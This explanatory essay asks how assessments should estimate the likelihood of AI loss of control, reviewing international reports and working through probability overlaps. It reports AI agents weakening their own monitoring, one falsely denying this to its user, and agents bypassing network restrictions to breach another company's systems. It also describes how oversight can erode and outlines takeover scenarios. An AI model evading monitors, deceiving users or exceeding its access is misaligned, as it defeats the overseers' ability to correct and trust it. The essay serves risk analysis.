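# Should scientific assessments give separate likelihoods for each kind of AI loss of control?

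## What do people mean by losing control of AI?

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) refers to a group of related concerns that people could become unable to direct, correct or stop the AI systems they build and use. The concern is about as old as computing, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it. It has recently reached governments, and the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, raised it in a public threat update in October 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an evidence review commissioned by the 30 countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, has a section on it.

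People still use the term "loss of control" loosely. One AI policy practitioner, interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, called it "poorly defined to date". This makes it hard to put a likelihood on it. If one forecaster is thinking of machines seizing power and another of doctors who can no longer work without software, they can give very different answers to the same question without disagreeing about anything. So whether a scientific assessment should publish one likelihood or several depends first on what the term covers. Four notions account for most of its uses.

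### Four notions under one name

*Takeover* means that AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs against people's wishes. It has never happened. In a hypothetical case, an AI system gains control of weapons or financial systems (examples from a House of Lords Library briefing) and uses them to stop governments from overruling it or switching it off. Takeover need not look like a war. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises three mechanisms that Bales set out in 2024: AI systems might exercise power over people directly, undermine people's power to get what they want, or come to play the key role in deciding humanity's future.

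*Oversight erosion* means that people become less able to monitor, understand and correct AI systems, whatever the cause. For example, the technology chief of one software company asked in June 2025 for output to be doubled using AI. Programmers there submit each code change for review before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Each human reviewer was handling about twice as many changes as before, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment. The rate at which the company had to undo changes stayed flat. This is one firm, and an unusually keen adopter of AI, but it shows how oversight can weaken simply because there is more work to review, even when no AI system does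 anything wrong.

There are technical causes too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed 25 experts for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which lists more than twenty ways today's oversight could degrade. For instance, AI models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, and future models might reason in hidden internal states instead of in text that people can read. Some of this loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight relies on. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that the institute's own tests showed many of these properties weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

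*Over-reliance* means that people or institutions depend on AI for decisions they can no longer check or make without it. The best-known measurements come from colonoscopy, where AI software marks suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In examinations done without the software, they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) 28.4% of the time before it came into routine use and 22.4% of the time in the three months afterwards. The comparison was not randomised, and a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop. A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies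 before, during and after use of such software, and found no significant loss of skill after it was removed. The two studies counted slightly different things, and the statistical margins of both are wide enough to include a small decline. Neither found doctors who could no longer do the job without the software, as they would have to be to fit the definition fully.

*Active evasion* means that an AI system acts to get round measures meant to monitor, correct or stop it. In October 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had weakened the monitoring on their own work. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that one of them then falsely denied this to its user. Both agents had treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring.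 OpenAI thinks the agents may have been harmlessly over-persistent with a task, but it has no satisfying explanation yet.

### Active and passive loss of control

Loss of control is often divided into active and passive kinds. In *active* loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or by making themselves hard to shut down. In *passive* loss of control, people hand decisions over to AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report* gives several reasons why they might. The systems' decisions may be too fast, opaque or complex for anyone to supervise properly. People may come to trust the systems and stop checking them, a habit that psychologists have documented with older kinds of automation. Or a company may delegate more than it would like to because its competitors already have.

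Active evasion is active by definition, and over-reliance is the standard passive case. Oversight erosion can be either. It was passive at the software company, but a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would erode oversight actively.

Researchers have focused mostly on active loss of control, and often on only one part of it. An AI system might escape control because someone deliberately built or instructed it to, or without anyone intending it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) covers only the unintended kind and adds another definition, under which developers have lost control once they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also restricts its section on loss of control to the active kind. A footnote links the passive kind to over-reliance and refers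 readers to the section on human autonomy. Statements about "loss of control" in the loss of control section therefore don't cover all four notions.

### An outcome, a behaviour and two conditions

The active–passive division obscures another difference that matters more for probabilities. Takeover is an outcome that either has or has not happened by any given date, so asking how likely it is makes sense without further specification.

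Active evasion is a behaviour that can occur any number of times. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. Because this behaviour has already occurred, there is little use in estimating the chance that it ever will. It is more useful to know how often it occurs per thousand tasks, how often it succeeds, and whether anyone notices in time.

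Oversight erosion and over-reliance come in degrees. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as the *degree* to which people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It is natural to report such a condition as a level, such as 68% of code changes. A probability only makes sense once someone has set a threshold and asked how likely the condition is to cross it.

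Some of the confusion is historical. According to *Signals in the Noise*, early writers on AI safety mostly treated loss of control as a threshold event, where a sufficiently capable system either remains under human control or does not. The view that it is a matter of degree came later, and both views are now in use.

### Two attempts to put the term in order

Chin and colleagues argue that most writers on the subject never define control. They define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and then achieving them reliably. The goals can't be things that would happen anyway, such as the sun rising, and success by luck does not count. Someone in control must be able to revise goals, sense what is going on and respond to it, have enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and coordinate the parts of the effort. Control can fail at any of these points.

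On this definition, control always belongs to someone at some level, so an employee can lose it while the company keeps it. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. A court that has to sift through large amounts of AI-generated fake evidence is less able to do what it sets out to do, even though no AI is running the court. People can lose some control to AI that falls far short of superintelligence (AI that would outdo humans at every mental task), and the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. This breadth is useful for comparing cases but less useful for forecasting, because Chin and colleagues deliberately let the meanings of "plausibly" and "reliably" depend on context, so someone still has to choose the threshold.

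In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) approach the problem from safety engineering and compare how three communities use the term. AI safety researchers apply it to anything from an AI's sudden escape from a laboratory to a gradual slide into dependence on AI. Writers on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) treat loss of control chiefly as a route to catastrophe. Engineers of safety-critical systems use the term more narrowly and practically, to mean that a system has gone outside the safe limits its controller is meant to maintain. A lift that moves with its doors open is out of control in this sense even if nobody falls, and even if every part worked as designed.

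The lift also illustrates a disagreement that Barrett and colleagues record. Some writers regard losing control of an AI system as a harm in itself, but more commonly people regard it as a hazardous state that may or may not lead to harm. Losing control and the resulting harm are separate events, and their probabilities may differ greatly. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. Barrett and colleagues also cite writers who doubt that traditional probabilistic methods can handle loss of control in complex systems that include AI. That objection applies to any published likelihood, whether it covers all kinds of loss of control or only one.

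### What a likelihood statement has to fix

"Loss of control is unlikely" is not yet a claim that anyone could check. Four things have to be settled before it becomes one.

Assessors first have to define the event, and naming a kind of loss of control doesn't quite do that. For active evasion, for example, they have to decide whether an agent that switches off a monitor because it misread an instruction has acted "to get round" anything. OpenAI's two cases count if only the behaviour matters, but may not if purpose matters.

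The likelihood also depends heavily on the severity threshold, as oversight erosion shows. "Human oversight of AI will erode" could mean any of three things. It could mean that the share of human-reviewed changes at the software company He and colleagues studied will drop below three-quarters, which has already happened. It could mean that this share will drop below half by the end of 2028, which a manager there could probably estimate reasonably well. Or it could mean that the developers of the most capable AI systems will become unable to tell, by any practical means, what those systems are doing. Forecasting that requires different evidence and different experts, and the estimates would vary widely.

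Official definitions differ in the same way. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, while the 2025 international report counts only cases with no clear path to regaining control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that an AI system already on the market could plausibly meet the European definition but not the international one, and it proposes its own grades, from deviation through bounded to strict loss of control. Even a strict definition can contain two thresholds. The 2026 international report counts cases where regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole classification on that distinction, because responders can still act in the first case.

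A likelihood estimate also needs a time horizon. Takeover by 2100 is at least as likely as takeover by 2030, because the longer period includes the shorter one. Two experts with different dates in mind will therefore give different numbers even if they agree about everything else.

Last, a statement has to make clear what it is conditional on. The 2025 international report judged that AI was unlikely to develop the capabilities for active loss of control within several years unless progress was extremely rapid, in which case nobody could rule it out. Turning that into one overall figure would require a probability for extremely rapid progress. A forecast also depends on whether it assumes today's safeguards or allows for whatever people do once they get worried.

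### Marginal, joint and conditional probability

An assessment that gave separate likelihoods for the four notions would also need terms for how the notions relate. For example, a commuter's diary of 100 working days might show that it rained on 30 days and that the train was late on 20, including 12 when it rained.

Suppose a commuter recorded 100 days, of which 30 were rainy, 20 had a late train, and 12 had both. The *marginal* probability of an event is its probability regardless of whether the other events happen, so it is 30% for rain and 20% for a late train. The *joint* probability is the probability that both happen, here 12%. It can't be calculated from the two marginal probabilities alone, so the commuter had to record which days had both. A *conditional* probability is the probability of one event given that another happens. Of the 30 rainy days, 12 had a late train, so the probability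 of a late train given rain is 40%, twice the marginal probability.

People easily confuse the probability of A given B with the probability of B given A. Of the 20 days with a late train, 12 were rainy, so the probability of rain given a late train is 60%, not 40%. With AI, the two probabilities could differ much more. An expert might be nearly certain that active evasion would have occurred if there were a takeover, but think that the probability of a takeover is only one in a thousand given that some AI system somewhere has evaded a monitor.

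## What do international assessments now say about how likely it is?

None of the main international documents on AI risk gives a numerical probability for loss of control. Most say only that experts disagree, or that the risk is growing. They also define loss of control differently, so two documents that seem to agree about its likelihood may be describing different events.

### Three camps in 2025, two in 2026

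According to the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and some saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the outcome could be so severe. In the chapter's summary box, this disagreement is about loss of control in general, with no date, but in the body text it is only about active loss of control within the next several years. A policymaker who read only the box would see a much broader claim.

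The February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* says that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to merit attention given its potential severity. It no longer includes a separate camp of experts who simply think it likely. Those experts need not have changed their minds, since anyone who thinks a disaster likely also thinks it likely enough to merit attention. But the new wording groups together people with very different views. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 1% and someone who puts it at 60% may well both think it merits attention.

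The body of the 2026 text instead divides experts by whether they think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Those who don't think so believe either that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The two groups therefore disagree about the consequences of losing control as well as whether it will happen. An expert who expected people to lose control of some AI system permanently, but doubted that the result would be a catastrophe, would be grouped with people who think control will hold. Neither edition gives the size of any group, so "some experts" could mean a handful or a majority.

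The definition also changed. In the 2025 edition, there had to be "no clear path to regaining control", while in the 2026 edition, regaining control has to be extremely costly or impossible. The two definitions overlap, but each covers cases that the other doesn't. Suppose an AI system has copied itself across thousands of rented servers, and engineers know that they could remove it by shutting down several large cloud providers for a month. This fits only the 2026 definition, because there is a clear path to regaining control but it is extremely costly. If instead nobody knows how to remove the copies until, two weeks later, an engineer finds that a cheap software update disables them all, this fits only the 2025 definition. There was no clear path for two weeks, but regaining control turned out to be cheap. A probability for one definition therefore can't be used for the other. If the two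 editions had published different probabilities, readers could not have told whether experts had changed their minds or were answering a new question.

The 2025 edition's judgement about the capabilities for active loss of control comes close to a forecast because it gives a rough timeframe (within several years) and a condition (no extremely rapid progress). It covers only what AI systems would be able to do, so it sets an upper limit on the likelihood of active loss of control, and the true likelihood could be anywhere below that limit. The 2026 section on loss of control contains no similar judgement and describes the timeline as uncertain.

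The chair of the 2026 edition, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes in a foreword that it draws on new research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research Institute to present more specific scenarios and forecasts, but the section on loss of control has no such forecast. That section lists several gaps in the evidence, including a lack of detailed threat modelling and of "uncertainty estimation" for the capabilities and behaviour that matter.

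### Where passive loss of control went

According to the 2026 footnote on passive loss of control, the section on human autonomy "partly" discusses such scenarios. That is accurate, since the section deals mainly with individuals, including their skills, beliefs and emotional attachment to chatbots. Neither this section nor the one on loss of control covers a hospital system or tax authority that could no longer work without AI.

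The evidence in the autonomy section is still useful. It includes the Polish colonoscopy study, which the section reports as finding a fall of about 6% in the detection rate. But the fall was six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate.

The section also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled material with suggestions from an AI system, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably. In another study, of 666 people, heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a questionnaire about their own critical thinking. This is a correlation, and it may arise because people who dislike effortful thinking use AI more.

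This evidence does not show over-reliance in the full sense, because the participants in the annotation experiment could have corrected the errors but often did not bother. The section also does not estimate how likely such habits are to turn into dependence for whole institutions. That estimate would have required a specific event, such as a national screening programme failing to meet its old standards when its software is switched off for a month.

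The 2025 edition came closer to covering the institutional problem, in a section on market concentration. It warned that if banks, hospitals and other critical services all relied on a few AI models, a flaw in one model could make many of them fail at once. It also said that nobody had an established way to model how such failures would spread. The 2026 edition has a narrower scope and no section on this subject.

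### Three conditions for active loss of control

The 2026 edition lists three conditions that would allow active loss of control. The 2025 edition listed two, and treated the setting in which people use an AI system mainly as a factor in how capable the system would have to be.

The first condition is *capability*. An AI system would need to be able to hide its behaviour from overseers, carry out long plans on its own and stop people from regaining control. Experts disagree about which combination of abilities would be enough, and how advanced those abilities would have to be.

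The second is *propensity*, the system's tendency to use those abilities against human control. A system might do this because someone instructs it to, but researchers more often worry about *misalignment*, where a system's behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users intend. Training can cause this by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

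The third is the *deployment environment*, especially what the AI can reach, what it has permission to do, and how critical the systems it works with are. An AI system that runs cloud servers has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

These conditions offer a way to build up an estimate in steps, although the report does not use them like that. The probability that all three hold is

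P(capability) × P(propensity, given capability) × P(environment, given both).

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 50% chance that AI systems will have the necessary capabilities by 2035. If they do, the expert sees a 20% chance that at least one such system will tend to use them against human control, and if that happens too, a 50% chance that people will have placed that system where it can do so. Multiplying these gives a 5% chance that all three conditions are met. If all three are necessary, active loss of control would be at most 5% likely, and less likely than that if people might still easily regain control after all three were met.

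The second and third figures have to be conditional, because one condition can affect another. Developers who noticed that a model was misbehaving might keep it away from critical systems, which would make the third condition less likely to hold. If the model hid its misbehaviour, they would have no such reason to restrict it. The report also describes competitive pressure on companies to cut back on safeguards that take time or money, which makes the third condition more likely to hold.

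The third condition also makes active loss of control harder to separate from passive loss of control than the footnote suggests. People decide which permissions an AI system gets. If they stop checking its work and let it run more on its own, they hand over control passively and also create the environment that active loss of control requires.

### What has changed since February 2026

The 2026 edition concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Some of the evidence for this went out of date within months.

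One finding was that long-term autonomous operation was "not yet feasible". Agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, but they failed at longer ones and lost track of their progress. In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, cited research showing that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. By December, the best agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

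The evidence on self-replication was already old when the February edition came out. Its chart of how well AI systems perform the steps needed to copy themselves to new computers covers two models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 (released in early 2025) and GPT-4o (released in 2024). The edition also reports that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. This is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

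The February edition also said that researchers had seen rudimentary forms of oversight evasion in laboratory settings. Then, between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to the UN panel's page for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The two OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring in October were doing routine coding work.

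The broader conclusion, that current systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks", is still defensible under the February definition, because people stopped the agents and nothing suggests that regaining control was close to impossible. But it can no longer rest on the claim that agents can't work for long, or that they evade oversight only in laboratories. It now depends much more on how well people monitor these systems and how quickly they respond.

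### The UN panel's two documents

In the section on AI agents in its July report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more agency, and that using AI to speed up AI research makes loss of control more likely still. The report does not estimate how likely it is. Significant growth could mean a rise from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand, or from 10% to 40%, and a government would respond very differently to those two changes.

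The panel is more specific about the economy than about loss of control, for which it reports nothing comparable. It cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and experienced forecasters. The economists' median forecast for annual growth in US total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) was about 1.2% for 2030, rising to between 1.9% and 2.0% if AI advances rapidly. Most of the disagreement among the experts remained even when they assumed the same pace of AI progress, which means that they differed mainly about how the economy would respond.

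The panel lists seven examples of areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions, and loss of control isn't among them either. The listed area closest to over-reliance is AI's effect on individuals and society, including human autonomy.

The report discusses most of the four notions, but in different places. It covers deceptive behaviour by AI models under measurement and agents. Weak human oversight comes up under agents and governance, where the panel observes that nobody has yet turned oversight into a measurable requirement. Over-reliance appears in passages on education, AI companions and skills. The report does not treat takeover separately, and the panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, one of the more obvious routes to takeover.

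The panel's second document, a brief from September 2026, is specifically about loss of control. According to the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the brief defines it as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. This is wider than either definition in the *International AI Safety Report* because it doesn't require that control be hard to regain. An agent that ignored its operators for an afternoon could count. Anything that meets the report's February 2026 definition should also meet this one, so loss of control must be at least as likely in the panel's sense as in the report's. Readers can't assume that the two documents use the term in the same way, even though Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

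The UN panel states in its description of the brief that it does not estimate the probability or timing of *severe* loss of control. The word "severe" implies at least two grades, and the disclaimer covers only the severe one. The press release adds that the panel does not treat its uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. The definition is broad enough to include some passive loss of control, but the brief examines one active route, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people want.

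Bengio's comment in the press release shows why the three conditions can't replace a probability. He said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it had all come together that summer in a real system. These closely match the conditions in the February report, yet the agents did not escape human control in that report's sense, because people stopped them. Each condition is a matter of degree, and all three can hold strongly enough to allow a serious security breach without allowing anything irreversible.

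### Singapore's research agenda and Europe's code of practice

Two other documents shape how governments and companies approach loss of control, although neither exists to forecast it.

The Singapore Consensus is an agenda for AI safety research. The 2025 version had three parts, on assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AISI, 2026), the July update from the country's AI safety institute, adds a chapter on society's resilience, including how to respond to incidents. Its chapter on control has a section on controlling and evaluating highly capable AI systems. A new companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles, which include keeping agents interruptible, keeping their behaviour legible and maintaining human oversight. These mostly address oversight erosion and active evasion. An agenda like this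 can reflect agreement that a problem deserves research, even among people who disagree widely about how likely it is.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how providers of the most capable models can meet their duties under EU law. It treats loss of control as one of four systemic risks. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Its definition of loss of control is close to the UN panel's and likewise doesn't require the loss to be lasting. California law also addresses loss of control, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook*.

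The code gives no likelihood. It calls for each provider to estimate the probability and severity of the systemic risks from its own model, in words or numbers. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital policy department, explains that providers must also assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. Because the code treats loss of control as a single risk, a company could give it one rating without distinguishing a model that evades monitoring from one that people have stopped checking. That rating would cover only the company's own model, and adding up several companies' ratings would not give a likelihood for the whole world.

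The table compares the documents using the four notions defined earlier. Few documents use those terms, so the middle column reflects what each one discusses.

| Document | Notions it covers | Likelihood it states |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, January 2025 | Takeover and active evasion in detail; over-reliance and passive oversight erosion briefly | Three camps: implausible, likely, or modest likelihood but severe. The necessary capabilities are unlikely within several years unless progress is extremely rapid |
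| *International AI Safety Report*, February 2026 | Takeover, active evasion and the oversight erosion that AI systems cause; over-reliance in a separate section on autonomy | Two camps for active loss of control: implausible, or likely enough to merit attention. None for over-reliance |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, July 2026 report | Active evasion, oversight erosion and over-reliance, in different sections | The risk grows significantly as AI systems gain agency; its section on agents gives no level |
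| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, September 2026 brief | Mainly active evasion, and how it could lead to severe loss of control | None; the panel does not estimate probability or timing |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 and July 2026 | Mainly oversight erosion and active evasion, as research problems | Sets research priorities, not likelihoods |
| EU code of practice | One systemic risk, which includes active evasion and oversight erosion | None; each provider estimates the risk from its own model |

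## How do the four notions overlap, and what happens when their probabilities are added?

Adding the likelihoods of the four notions would usually overstate the chance of losing control in some way, because one future can belong to several categories. A hospital network might depend on AI for diagnoses, have no staff left who could check them, and run a model that tampers with the auditors' logs. This one future counts as over-reliance, oversight erosion and active evasion. If an assessment gave a separate likelihood for each notion, readers would be tempted to add the four numbers.

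The size of the error depends on how often the categories occur together. They may occur together because one contains another, one causes another, or something else causes both.

### When one category contains another

Most takeover scenarios also involve active evasion, since an AI system that seized power would have to get past people trying to stop it. The scenarios in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for instance, require AI systems to undermine oversight in sophisticated ways. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, likewise uses "takeover" only for cases where AI systems actively seize power, and sets aside the possibility that AI makes the world too complex for people to understand and shape.

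If every takeover involves active evasion, takeover can't be more likely than active evasion. An expert who put takeover at 10% and active evasion at 6% would be making a mistake, because the 6% should already include every takeover. Assessors could use this rule to check experts' answers, as long as both questions had the same deadline.

However, some definitions of takeover don't require evasion. *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios*, a post introducing work by Sam Clarke and a co-author, defines takeover as a scenario in which AI systems with undesirable goals make the most consequential decisions about the future. People could bring that about by giving those decisions to AI systems.

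People already publicly debate whether humanity should ever hand authority to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, publicly opposed any such handover. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes.

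A takeover, in the sense used here, has to be against people's wishes, so a willing handover is not in itself a takeover, but it could turn into one. A government might hand over power although most of its citizens object. Or nearly everyone might agree at first, change their minds ten years later, and find that they can't take back control of the decisions without shutting down the electricity grid. An AI system doesn't have to get round any safeguard in either case. Anthropic says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and such training could make active evasion less likely while leaving both routes open.

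*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose their influence through a series of small improvements in AI, without AI systems coordinating to seek power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, describes one account in which AI systems run society and people never challenge them. If nobody objects, this is hard to classify as takeover and looks more like extreme over-reliance. Assessors would therefore have to decide whose wishes count, and at what point in time, before they could say whether a gradual scenario is a takeover.

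The severity threshold can also leave some takeovers outside the evasion category. AI agents have already evaded monitoring briefly, so assessors might count only evasion that goes undetected for at least a month. A takeover that was over within a week would then not count as evasion, even if it involved a great deal of it. Assessors can either define the categories so that every takeover counts as evasion, or ask experts separately how likely takeover is without active evasion.

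### When one category causes another

Over-reliance can weaken oversight, because people who can no longer do a task without AI are less able to notice when the AI does it wrong. The evidence for this link is thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who argue that weaker decision-making skills could make people worse at overseeing AI in critical sectors, but it calls such effects on society "highly speculative".

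Unlike containment, a causal link doesn't have to hold every time. A bank could depend entirely on AI to approve loans while a regulator checked the results with its own staff and test cases. The bank would be over-reliant, but oversight would not have eroded much. The software company whose reviewers fell behind is closer to the opposite case, because human review declined even though nothing suggests the programmers could no longer do it.

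Causes can also run in several directions. An agent that switches off its monitor reduces oversight, and weak oversight makes it easier for the next agent to do the same. Other links make a combination less likely. If a hospital discovered that its diagnostic system had been tampering with logs, it might go back to having doctors check every scan, in which case active evasion would have reduced over-reliance.

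### When something else causes both

Competition could drive several kinds of loss of control at once, since it can push companies both to delegate more to AI and to cut back on safeguards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly treats routes to catastrophe as neither mutually exclusive nor independent, partly because competition may weaken the safeguards against all of them.

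The pressure can spread beyond one industry. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, companies that gain from replacing people with AI will use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which will help them grow richer. Governments might otherwise have slowed the process, but they would be under the same pressure.

A common cause makes two events coincide more often, even if neither affects the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance of an intense race between AI companies. If there is a race, oversight erosion has a probability of 40% and over-reliance 60%. If there isn't, the probabilities are 10% and 20%. Averaging over the two possibilities gives overall probabilities of 25% for oversight erosion and 40% for over-reliance.

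If the two events were independent, both would happen in 10% of futures (25% × 40%). With the race as a common cause, both happen in 24% of futures with a race and 2% of those without, which averages to 13%. An expert who knew only the two marginal probabilities could not tell whether 10% or 13% was right.

### Adding without counting twice

The commuter's diary described earlier had 30 rainy days and 20 days with a late train. Adding these gives 50, but 12 days had both and so were counted twice. Subtracting them once leaves 38 days with rain, a late train or both. This is the rule of *inclusion and exclusion* for two events:

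P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Here "A or B" includes the case where both happen. With three events, the rule has another step:

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C)

A future in which all three events happen is added three times, once for each event, and then subtracted three times, once for each pair. The last term adds it back so that it is counted once.

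A single likelihood for a broad definition would also be the probability of at least one event. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, defines loss of control to include both people passively giving up control and AI systems actively undermining it. Anyone who estimated the two parts separately would need to know how much they overlap before comparing the results with an estimate for the whole.

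Fully describing how the four notions overlap takes 15 numbers. Each event either happens or doesn't, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible combinations, from none of the four to all of them. The 16 probabilities add up to 100%, so the last one follows from the other 15. The four marginal probabilities supply only four of the 15 numbers. The other eleven could be the joint probabilities for the six pairs, the four groups of three, and all four together.

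If takeover always involves active evasion, the four combinations with takeover but no evasion are impossible. That leaves 12 combinations and slightly reduces how many numbers are needed, to 11. The marginal probabilities still supply four of them.

### What the marginals can show by themselves

Even without any joint probabilities, we know that the probability of at least one event happening can't be lower than the largest individual probability. If over-reliance has a probability of 40%, the chance that one or more of the events happen is at least 40%. It is exactly 40% if the other events happen only in futures that also have over-reliance.

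The probability that at least one of the four events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, and never more than 100%. It equals the sum only if no two of the events ever happen together.

The sum of the probabilities is the *expected number* of categories that occur, however much the categories overlap. Imagine 100 equally likely futures, each with a tick for every category it belongs to. A category with a probability of 30% gets 30 ticks, and one with a probability of 40% gets 40. That makes 70 ticks across 100 futures, or an average of 0.7 per future. The average is the same whether the ticks fall on 70 different futures or on only 40, 30 of which have two ticks.

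An expert's probabilities can therefore correctly add up to more than 100% if the categories overlap. Such a total means that the expert expects more than one category to occur on average.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an expert has agreed definitions and thresholds for all four notions, and gives these probabilities that each will occur by 2040:

- takeover: 4%
- active evasion: 30%
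- oversight erosion: 25%
- over-reliance: 40%

The four probabilities add up to 99%, but the probability of at least one of the four could be anywhere from 40% to 99%, depending on how much they overlap. The probability that none of them happens could therefore be as high as 60%, so the sum doesn't show that some loss of control is almost certain, or that people have only a 1% chance of staying in control.

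If the four events were independent, meaning that learning whether some of them had happened wouldn't change the expert's estimates for the others, the chance of avoiding all four would be 96% × 70% × 75% × 60%, or about 30%, and the probability of at least one would be about 70%. But the events probably aren't independent, for the reasons already given.

If takeover by definition always involves active evasion, the 4% is already part of the 30%. The upper limit on the total therefore falls from 99% to 95%, while the lower limit stays at 40%.

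Next, suppose the expert thinks that half of the futures with over-reliance also have oversight erosion. The joint probability is half of 40%, or 20%, so the probability of at least one of these two is 25% + 40% − 20% = 45%. Active evasion, at 30%, might happen entirely within those futures or entirely outside them. The probability of at least one of the four notions is therefore between 45% and 75%. Without the containment assumption, takeover could add 4 points, raising the upper limit to 79%.

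| What the expert has told the assessors | Lowest possible probability of at least one | Highest possible probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| The four marginals only | 40% | 99% |
| The marginals, and that takeover always involves active evasion | 40% | 95% |
| The marginals, and that half of over-reliance futures have oversight erosion | 45% | 79% |
| All of the above | 45% | 75% |

The one joint probability shrinks the range from 59 points to 34, while the containment assumption alone shrinks it only to 55. Containment helps less because takeover is so unlikely in this example that its overlap with the other events hardly affects the range. If experts have time for only a few joint probabilities, it makes sense to ask first about pairs in which both events are fairly likely.

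The 20% figure implies that only 5% of futures have oversight erosion without over-reliance, out of the 60% without over-reliance. Oversight erosion would therefore have a probability of 50% with over-reliance and about 8% without it. An expert who said "half" as a rough guess might not accept the 8% figure, so assessors should calculate it and ask whether the expert agrees.

With a few more joint probabilities, the range becomes a single figure. Suppose the expert adds that active evasion occurs with oversight erosion in 12% of futures, with over-reliance in 14%, and with both in 9%. Takeover is inside active evasion, so the rule for three events is enough:

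30% + 25% + 40% − 12% − 14% − 20% + 9% = 58%

This is 12 points below the figure that independence would give. Assuming independence would also understate the chance of several things going wrong together. It gives a 3% chance that active evasion, oversight erosion and over-reliance all occur, while this expert puts it at 9%. Those futures may be especially dangerous, because AI systems would be evading control when people could neither check them nor easily do without them.

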